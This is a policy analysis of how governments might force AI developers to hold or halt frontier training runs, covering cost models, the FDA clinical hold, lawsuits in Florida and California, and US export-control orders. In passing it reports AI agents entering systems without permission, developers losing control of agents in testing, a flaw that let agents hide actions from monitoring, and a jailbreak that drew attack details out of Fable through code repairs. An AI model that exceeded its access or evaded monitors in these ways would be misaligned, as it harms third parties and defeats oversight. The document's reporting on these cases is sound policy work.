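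perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(correct token))

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. A limit of this kind would forbid a developer to train a model whose perplexity falls below an agreed number.

The comparison works only if developers use the same test text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens. RL can also make a model much better at using software without making it better at predicting text, which is one reason to add other measurements. Pachocki suggested keeping the limits until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", which a government would have to name if it turned his proposal into a demand.

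### Loose wording and wide wording

A developer that wants to keep training can follow the wording of a demand while defeating its purpose. Suppose a government caps any single run at 10^26 FLOP. The developer uses 6 × 10^25, saves a checkpoint, and starts what it calls a new run from that checkpoint with another 6 × 10^25. Neither run exceeds the cap, but training the finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26. Officials can prevent this by counting all the computation used to train a model, including what was used to train the checkpoint it started from.

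A developer told to stop "training" can just as easily rename the work. It may have the model attempt tasks while software records its scores, call this evaluation, and later train on the results. It may also train a second model to imitate the first. A demand that describes the act, such as adjusting the weights of R-17 or of any model that learns from its outputs, is harder to evade than one that relies on the developer's labels. Orders about finished models are easier to write because the models already have names and customers. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department could simply tell Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

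Officials who fear such tricks may word a demand too broadly. A ban on "developing AI models" would cover speech-recognition programs, the small models that researchers build to study dangerous behaviour, and the extra training that teaches a released model to refuse harmful requests. A ban on all tool use could stop the tests that officials need before they can lift the hold. Broad wording therefore raises C without reducing the danger much, and it gives the developer sympathetic examples to show a judge. OpenAI's own September pause was also broad, but the company could decide what it covered.

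### The clinical hold as a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already stop one experiment without stopping the rest of a company's work. Under section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it can issue a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial of an experimental drug or suspends a trial in progress. A hold can cover one study or several. During a hold, the trial's sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for it) may not give the drug to new patients. The sponsor should also take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

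The rules limit the grounds on which officials can act. For an early trial, the main ones are:

- The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators are not qualified to run it.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
- The sponsor has not supplied enough information for officials to assess the risks.

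In later trials the FDA can also object that the study's design is clearly unable to meet its stated objectives.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold on a clinical trial. It can give the order by telephone, but it must identify the studies and briefly explain the reason. It must also send a written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days. The sponsor responds by correcting the problems or otherwise satisfying the agency that the trial can proceed. Once the sponsor has sent a complete response and asked in writing for the hold to end, the FDA has 30 calendar days to lift or keep the hold and explain why. If the agency misses that deadline, the sponsor still may not restart the trial. A sponsor that disagrees with the FDA's reasons can ask the agency to reconsider.

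This procedure supplies nearly everything in the model demand. Its main advantage is that the FDA knows about the trial beforehand, because a sponsor normally has to file an application and then wait 30 days before giving anyone the drug. An agency that wanted to hold a training run would need similar notice to name the run and the dangerous part of it. The rule on missing information would also be useful, because it prevents a sponsor from avoiding a hold by telling officials too little. Without such a rule, an AI developer may benefit from withholding information.

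The FDA's timetable would suit training runs less well. If the agency took 30 days to explain a hold in writing and another 30 to answer the sponsor, it would delay the trial by at least 60 days, about twice the length of a month-long run. An agency overseeing AI developers would need to respond within days. It would also have to decide whether a halt continues or expires if officials do nothing. An FDA hold continues until officials lift it, which protects patients when the agency is busy. The model demand instead has an expiry date, which protects the developer if officials stall.

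A clinical hold can apply to one sponsor while its competitors' trials continue, but the sponsor knows that its competitors are subject to the same rules and could also face a hold. A developer that receives a one-off demand has no assurance that its competitors could face the same demand.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Few of these features appear in the most prominent attempt by a US official to stop training. On 28 September 2026 James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, asked a circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, meaning an order that applies until the court decides the case. The motion belongs to a lawsuit that began on 1 June with the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). WPTV lists six requests. OpenAI would have to:

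- refrain from developing new AI models unless independent outsiders supply safety guardrails and approve the work
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- check ages properly and get verifiable consent from parents before gathering data on under-13s
- drop its claims that ChatGPT is safe, reliable or accurate, and show a warning about the risks at every login
- prevent ChatGPT from presenting itself as having feelings or consciousness, including by using the first person
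- give up "conversation prolongation" as a way to keep people engaged

Only the first request concerns training. It covers new models in general rather than a particular run, and "developing" could include anything from pretraining to a minor software update. It would require outside approval before going ahead, but doesn't specify who would give it or what a model would have to pass. On George's scale it goes further than a halt, because OpenAI would lose the power to decide what to train, at least until the case ended.

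News organisations have read the request differently. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, described a temporary stop until additional safety measures are in place. Tom's Hardware read it as requiring an independent third party to approve development for as long as the case runs. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), a commentary hostile to the company, described a restriction on release, under which OpenAI could keep existing models in Florida but could not release future ones there unless it met every condition. The Blaze's reading fits the reported wording poorly, but a company deciding whether to comply would want to know which outcome the state was seeking.

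Uthmeier could have based a narrower demand on his own evidence. The incidents he cited, including the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the programming service RubyGems and a breach of an Australian government website, all involved agents reaching external systems they had no permission to enter. He could have asked OpenAI to keep models in training off the internet until an outside examiner had tested the barriers. That would have addressed most of that evidence and burdened OpenAI far less.

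#### A consumer law applied to training

The motion relies on Florida's consumer-protection law, the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A party that wants a temporary injunction usually has to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without one and that money could not make up for the loss. Uthmeier argued that the state need not prove either and only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, because the act expressly authorises injunctions.

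This argument makes an injunction easier to get, but it rests the request about training on a law about how businesses treat consumers. If OpenAI misled customers by calling ChatGPT safe, the obvious remedy is to make it stop saying so, which is another of the six requests. A judge would need a further reason to control models that no customer has used. The lawsuit's other claims may provide one. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* lists negligence, defective design and public nuisance among them, though it describes a case built mainly around ChatGPT and children's data.

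The lawsuit also seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. These penalties are for what OpenAI has already done, and halting a run would not remove them, so they add no pressure to halt. Florida could change that by offering to drop them in return for a halt.

#### Reach beyond Florida

The request about minors is expressly limited to Florida, but the request about development, as reported, is not. If a judge limited that request to Florida too, OpenAI could train elsewhere. A wider order is conceivable, because American courts can sometimes order a defendant under their jurisdiction to act outside their own state. But Sam Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him personally, which could keep the order from binding one of the people the state most wants to restrain.

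The two sides had already spent much of the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, and Florida accused the company of trying to delay it. The federal judge sent it back because her court lacked jurisdiction over the state's consumer-protection claims, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) on 10 September. A developer could complete two consecutive month-long training runs in those ten weeks. A deadline that depends on a court's timetable is therefore a poor way to stop a run in progress, unless the judge grants emergency relief.

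#### Six demands at once

Uthmeier made the dispute harder for OpenAI to end by adding five requests about ChatGPT to the one about training. Even if the company accepted outside approval of new models, it would still face a fight over children's accounts, its advertising and the chatbot's use of the word "I". His public campaign for the motion gave those subjects more weight than training. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes three slogans he used in a video, none about developing new models: "Stop calling it safe. Stop pretending it's human. Stop selling it to kids."

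Joining the requests makes sense in litigation. Lawyers normally ask for everything they want in one case, and a judge can grant some requests and refuse others. The judge here could keep minors off ChatGPT without ordering any change to training. But a company reading the motion as an offer would find no single step that would settle the matter.

#### One company or the whole industry

OpenAI responded to Florida by calling for industry-wide rules, and it made a similar objection to a later California lawsuit. Its spokesman said California appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

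OpenAI's answer to Florida is convenient, since the Highlands County judge can't grant what the company says it wants. An injunction binds the parties to a case, and Florida sued only OpenAI and Altman, so the order wouldn't bind other developers. The state legislature could write a rule for every developer, but in 2026 an AI bill of rights with protections for consumers and minors died in the Florida House. The speaker said regulation was better left to the federal government, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times in October.

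In a letter to California's governor on 20 October, OpenAI backed industry requirements for "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An annual audit is much milder than outside approval of each new model, so the letter does not show that OpenAI would accept Florida's condition, even if its rivals had to meet it too.

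Uthmeier tried to close that gap by quoting Altman's statement to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. In the motion, he invites OpenAI to agree to the requested orders. Altman could sincerely hold that view and still object to letting a Florida court decide who judges the case for each model.

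No court is publicly known to have ruled on the motion. OpenAI's most capable models were already on hold when Uthmeier filed it, so a short order would have had little effect on the company at first. The dispute was over who would decide when training resumed. OpenAI made that decision itself three days later. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

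### California's suit over testing

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it trains and tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". It also alleges that during training and experiments, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards that it builds into its released models. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public, according to Xinhua. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and the surrender of any resulting profits.

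This complaint is more closely connected to the danger than Florida's motion is, and OpenAI could probably satisfy an order about secure testing without giving up a model. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has already promised "more isolated" environments and more resources for intervening quickly when models misbehave. The order would still need to define how isolated an environment must be and who will test it. Otherwise, OpenAI and Bonta could disagree about whether the company has complied.

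Bonta may not yet know enough to be more specific. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint accuses the company of withholding details and answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". Without those details, a state can describe the kind of experiment it objects to but will struggle to identify the specific run.

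## What each side has at stake

One of George's conditions for a successful threat is that the target believes the coercer cares more about the outcome (asymmetry of motivation). In a dispute over a training run, the developer can easily care more, because the run may decide whether the company stays among the leaders, while officials have many other concerns. Officials can reduce this disadvantage by asking for less, which gives the developer less reason to resist.

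Suppose officials would pay $10 billion to eliminate the danger from a training run. Cancelling the run would do that but cost the developer $20 billion, so the developer would have more at stake than the officials. A six-week hold for tests and repairs might remove 60 per cent of the danger, which is worth $6 billion to the officials, and cost the developer $1.5 billion. The officials would then have more at stake. Shrinking the demand further doesn't always help. A two-day hold would cost the developer very little, but officials would have no reason to fight for it if two days is too short to find the fault.

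### What a six-week hold costs

If w is the length of a hold in weeks, L is the value of the lead lost in a week, and I is the weekly cost of idle computing power, then

C = w × (L + I)

With L at $200 million and I at $50 million, six weeks cost 6 × $250 million, or $1.5 billion. Those figures are illustrative, but the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before going public, gives some idea of whether they are the right size.

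Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival developer that also rents out chips, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is roughly $715 million a week, so $50 million would pay for a week's use of about 7 per cent of the capacity under this one arrangement. A frontier run could easily need more. But chips seldom sit idle for long, because engineers can use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments. The developer pays for them either way. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025 and owes it whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

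The value of a lead is harder to estimate. Yeni Şafak also reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the 80 per cent share held in that quarter, recent models brought in about $1 billion a week. A company whose next model is a week late keeps most of that money, since customers go on using the current one. Setting L at $200 million assumes the company loses about a fifth of it. That fraction is a guess, and lost revenue overstates lost profit.

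The formula also assigns the same loss to every week of a hold. But a developer with a two-month lead may lose little in the first weeks and a great deal in the week a rival overtakes it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week hold would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

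### How the cost changes during a run

A six-week hold delays the finished model by about six weeks whether it comes before or during the training run, but a hold during the run is harder to plan around. Before the run starts, the developer can find other work for the chips and does not know whether the model will be any good. By the middle of the run, it knows more about the model it would be delaying.

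The cost of cancellation rises faster. A developer that cancels gives up the expected value of the finished model, but saves the money that it would still have had to spend. If s is the chance that the run succeeds, V is the value of a successful model and R is the remaining cost of training it, then

loss from cancellation = s × V − R

The formula excludes money already spent because the developer cannot recover it by continuing, though managers may find it hard to ignore. The table is based on the assumptions that a successful model is worth $25 billion, that training it costs $5 billion, and that a week's delay to a run certain to succeed costs the developer $220 million by shrinking its lead. For less certain runs, the cost of a week's delay is $220 million times the chance of success, rounded.

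| Stage | Chance of success | Remaining cost | Lost lead per week | Idle computing per week | Six-week hold | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 60% | $5bn | $130m | none | $0.8bn | $10bn |
| Midway | 90% | $2.5bn | $200m | $50m | $1.5bn | $20bn |
| Near completion | 100% | none | $220m | $50m | $1.6bn | $25bn |

In this example, a hold costs about twice as much midway through the run as before it. That cost hardly rises afterward, while the cost of cancellation keeps rising. If compliance lowers the chance of punishment by 30 percentage points, as in the earlier example, a government seeking cancellation would have to threaten more than $33 billion of harm before the run and more than $83 billion near the end. A late hold can cost more than the table shows if the developer has promised customers a launch date or expects a rival to launch first.

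### What officials learn as the run goes on

Officials know least about a model before training starts, when stopping it would be cheapest. At that point they have only the developer's plan, which may include how much computing power the developer will use and the kinds of tasks it will train the model on. Once the developer has saved checkpoints, examiners can test them.

Imagine that officials expect one planned run in ten to produce a dangerous model. They have a test for checkpoints that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the test flags a checkpoint, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

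(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 47 per cent

If the checkpoint passes, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Officials could hardly have justified a halt at the start, but they now have a strong case for one if the checkpoint fails and almost none if it passes.

OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows how quickly such knowledge can change. On 7 August 2026 the company thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws during one evaluation, and in another built an attack that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI did this testing itself, so a government without its own examiners would have known only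 what the company chose to share.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Testing a checkpoint from early pretraining reveals little about the skills that RL will add, and once RL is under way the model may already be attacking outside systems. The government and the developer could avoid this problem by agreeing before the run to a short hold for testing between pretraining and RL. The developer could then plan other work for its chips during the hold, which would bring the cost closer to that in the first row of the table.

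### OpenAI's holds

The developers' pauses in 2026 are the best available evidence of what a developer loses when training is put on hold. OpenAI described the first in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could restart. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

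OpenAI said it took these measures because of the attack and the early signs of Astra's hacking ability. It continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and announced no halt to pretraining. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did say that monitoring a model's activity, a lasting expense, takes extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the model uses to produce its outputs. If all $50 million of weekly computing in the example needed such monitoring, the bill would rise by about $10 million a week for as long as the run continued. The formula for a hold leaves out such costs because they begin when the hold ends.

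During its second pause, which lasted 11 days in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 September, two days into the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody has published an estimate of how many customers, if any, OpenAI lost as a result.

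### Anthropic's delay

On 19 August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. The formula also omits the cost of moving staff, which can continue after the machines are back in use.

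Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It exempted smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

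The delay came before pretraining began, the least expensive point in the table. Meanwhile, rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and Anthropic itself launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. All of these models came from earlier training, so the delay is likely to hurt Anthropic most in 2027, when its next model arrives late.

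Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Its shares still rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this does not mean the delay cost the company nothing. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors knew about most of it before the shares began trading. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches.

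Tech Trenches also complains that outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, so a company that had always meant to begin in January could make the same announcement. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even if the dates are right, outsiders cannot tell from them how much the company lost, because only Anthropic knows how it used the chips in the meantime and how far it has fallen behind its own plans.

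Officials should also be wary of treating a voluntary pause as proof that a compulsory one would do little harm. A company that pauses by choice expects to gain something, perhaps fewer break-ins or a better reputation, and it picks a time and scope that suit it. The pauses of 2026 show that leading developers can get through holds of two to six weeks, but not how much harm a hold of the same length could do if officials chose the timing.

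### Why a developer may refuse a cheap demand

A developer may resist a government demand even when complying would do it almost no harm. Todd Sechser offered an explanation in *Goliath's Curse* (2010), an article about why powerful states so often fail when they threaten much weaker ones. He argued that targets fear giving in will invite more demands, and that this fear is greatest when the challenger is powerful. The challenger could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but it may offer too little because it does not know how much the target values its reputation for standing firm.

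Suppose officials ask a developer to isolate a run from the internet for a few weeks, at a cost of $100 million. As in the earlier example, the developer would pay up to $3 billion to reduce its risk of punishment. But it also thinks that agreeing would raise by 40 percentage points the chance of needing official approval for every later run, which would cost it $8 billion. The expected cost of agreeing is then $100 million plus 0.4 × $8 billion, or $3.3 billion, so it refuses. Officials who see only the $100 million will probably conclude that the company is being unreasonable or hiding something.

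Refusing can also damage a developer's reputation. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 warning that development might outpace people's ability to control it. A company that rejected a modest safety measure could find it harder to keep employees who share that concern. A company should also have less fear of setting a precedent if it has already set one itself. Condon reported that OpenAI said in September it expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that any interruption to training was intolerable, though it could still object to officials choosing when to pause.

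### Pressure on one developer or on all of them

Most of the cost of a hold comes from rivals that keep working. In the six-week example, the lost lead accounts for $1.2 billion of the $1.5 billion. If the government imposed the same hold on every American developer, L might fall from $200 million a week to $40 million, the part lost to foreign competitors. The hold would then cost 6 × ($40 million + $50 million), or $540 million, and the threat needed to obtain it would drop from just over $5 billion to just over $1.8 billion. Each developer would also have less reason to fear further demands, since obeying a rule that binds everyone reveals little about how easily officials could pressure it.

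Developers have trouble arranging joint limits on training without government help. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts, and it argued against one developer pausing while others carried on. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits together, which he thought would let them do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But competitors that agree to restrict their output risk breaking antitrust law, so his plan depends on an exemption from the US government, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

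Whether a shared hold would last depends on what the rivals want. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, built by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. Under some conditions both would rather pause, but each fears the other will carry on. A hold enforced on both would solve that problem. Under other conditions the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The laggard then has a strong incentive to break any agreement, so it would need close monitoring.

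A hold that applies equally to every developer can still cost some far more than others. A six-week hold might barely affect a developer between runs but cost one in the middle of reinforcement learning more than a billion dollars. It would also tend to preserve the current ranking of developers, which suits the leader better than a company about to overtake it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's proposals partly because he believed that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers.

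### The government's competing aims

Officials may fear a training run and still have strong reasons to let it continue. In September 2026, President Trump explained his refusal to put on "brakes" by saying that those who wanted to stop American progress did so "because we're leading China by a lot". Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Both were talking about AI development in general, not a particular run.

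Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, so a six-week halt to all American frontier training would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of it, assuming Chinese developers kept working. Halting a single company would reduce the lead less. If that company were four weeks ahead of the next American developer, the national lead would shrink by no more than four weeks, because the second company would become the American leader. Developers would find a common halt much easier to accept, but a government worried about China has more reason to avoid one because it would reduce the national lead the most.

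Money is also at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale, and it owes far more than that to the companies that supply its computing power. Its shareholders include Google and Amazon, which are also its suppliers and resellers. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund worries that disappointing profits from AI could lower share prices, make debts harder to repay, and prevent promised revenue from arriving. An official who halted a major run would have to consider whether investors might see it as the start of something bigger. Anthropic's share price after its own announcement suggests that a short delay need not cause a panic, but investors might react differently to a government order.

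Agencies also want to use the models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the terms of military use, and officials who were counting on a more capable model would be reluctant to delay it. A government with all these aims wants a hold only if the harm it expects to prevent outweighs the lost lead, the economic damage and the delay to its own work combined. Different departments will weigh each of these very differently.

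The administration's record on model releases is much less relaxed than its statements about training. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, notes that the administration's restrictions took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and describes a secret "de facto licensing system" for American frontier models. The two positions are compatible because restricting a finished model can keep a dangerous tool away from foreign hackers while its developer trains the next one, whereas stopping a training run would slow the developer down. Axios reported that when OpenAI decided in August to delay Astra's release, a White House official said only that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

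### The case for slowing down

The lawmakers and researchers who want to slow AI development weigh these aims differently. The employees' open letter urged the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI development. The Center for American Progress argues that Bessent's objection depends on China refusing to cooperate, which American officials could test by asking. It notes that President Xi has called for AI to remain "always under human control". Chinese leaders may mean something different by those words, and the think tank admits that nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

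Amodei fears that AI agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage came to $200 billion, a hold that lowered the chance of such an attack by one percentage point would be worth $2 billion, more than the $1.5 billion it cost the developer in the example. The developer would bear nearly all of the cost, while most of the benefit would go to other people, so it might refuse a hold that was clearly worthwhile for the country as a whole. Amodei wants a law to slow AI development, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

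A hold helps only if the developer uses the time well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's changes of pace were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by individual companies. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September supports his view that time can help, since its agents found flaws that the company could then repair. But two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified the repairs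 when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

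## Legal powers of the developer's own government

People who follow AI policy disagree about whether US law lets the government pause a training run. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group that forecasts AI development, argues that the government "could already require US companies to pace frontier AI development today". A reader of the AI Futures post replied, "There is no law that lets anyone do this." No federal statute plainly lets an official stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. But several let officials inflict heavy losses on a company that refuses a request, so officials could use the threat of those losses to press for a pause they can't clearly order.

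### Laws written for other purposes

The table lists the main powers that officials could threaten to use. Most are easier to apply to the sale or use of a finished model than to its training.

| Power | Legal basis | Who decides | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department | Hours, by letter to one company | Release and use, including use by a developer's foreign staff |
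| Defence production orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | President or department heads | Days | Could claim a cluster's chips for defence work; no clear power to ban a run |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | President | Days, after declaring an emergency | Property and dealings in which foreigners have an interest |
| Procurement bans | Military and civilian purchasing laws | Department heads and contracting officials | Days to months | Sales to the government and sometimes to its contractors |
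| Investigations | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, among others | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Months to years | Unfair or deceptive practices, which might include some training |
| Court orders | The law under which the plaintiff sues | A judge | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Training, if that law covers it |
| State frontier-AI laws | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among others | State officials | Days for incident reports, longer for penalties | Disclosure about models and their risks; no power to halt a run |

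The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress wrote it to increase production, so it is better suited to demanding more work from a developer than to halting a training run. An official could still use it to interrupt a run indirectly, by ordering the data centre's owner to give its chips to defence work. The developer could argue in court that the order was a pretext if the government didn't have enough real defence work to keep the chips in use.

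In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to report current and planned training runs above 10^26 calculations, along with the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar order would give officials notice of a run in time to make a demand, but no right to stop it.

The president can use emergency economic powers only after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. He can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. These powers might cover a training run that a foreign company pays for, or one in a rented data centre abroad. They fit poorly when an American company trains a model in Texas and the danger is that the model will escape the company's control.

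A procurement ban reduces the developer's sales but leaves its cluster running, so it can affect a training run only if the threat of a ban persuades the developer to halt or change the run. Officials also have to defend a ban in court, and a judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

The FTC investigates unfair and deceptive business practices. It works slowly, but its remedies can be far-reaching. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, of misleading customers about facial recognition, and Everalbum agreed in a settlement to delete the models it had built from customers' photos. This is the closest American precedent for an order to delete weights, but it came long after training had ended, and the complaint was about customers' data rather than what the models could do.

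A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. A longer order requires a hearing, and the plaintiff must identify a law that the training run breaks. Florida used a consumer-protection law for its motion against OpenAI because it had no law written for AI training.

State frontier-AI laws apply to companies that train very large models, but they mainly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't allow state officials to order a halt, and a $1 million penalty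 is small compared with the $1.5 billion cost of a hold in the earlier example. An incident report could still help another official write a usable demand, since it may show which run went wrong.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The administration has used the fastest of these powers, export control, against finished models. In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards of Mythos 5, a model skilled at finding security flaws. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

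Researchers at Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then reported a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). They told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on Friday 12 June, although people familiar with the matter said he was concerned about frontier models in general.

The method was ordinary, as Zvi describes it in *AI #173*. A user gave Fable some software and asked it to fix the code. Fable found and repaired the security flaws, and the user could work out from the repairs how to attack the original version. Fable would have refused a direct request to break into a server. Officials telephoned Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. They later complained that he had not taken the problem seriously enough.

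In a letter that Anthropic received at 5.21 that afternoon, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A person close to Anthropic told The Irish Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its customers' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Zvi explains in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. Its other models stayed available.

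#### Anthropic's objections and the government's reasons

In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had watched a demonstration of what it believed was the technique in question, which had uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the US government and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, and that no company could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak.

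Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, they would in effect stop all new releases by frontier developers. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models. It wanted officials to use that power through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", The Irish Times reported.

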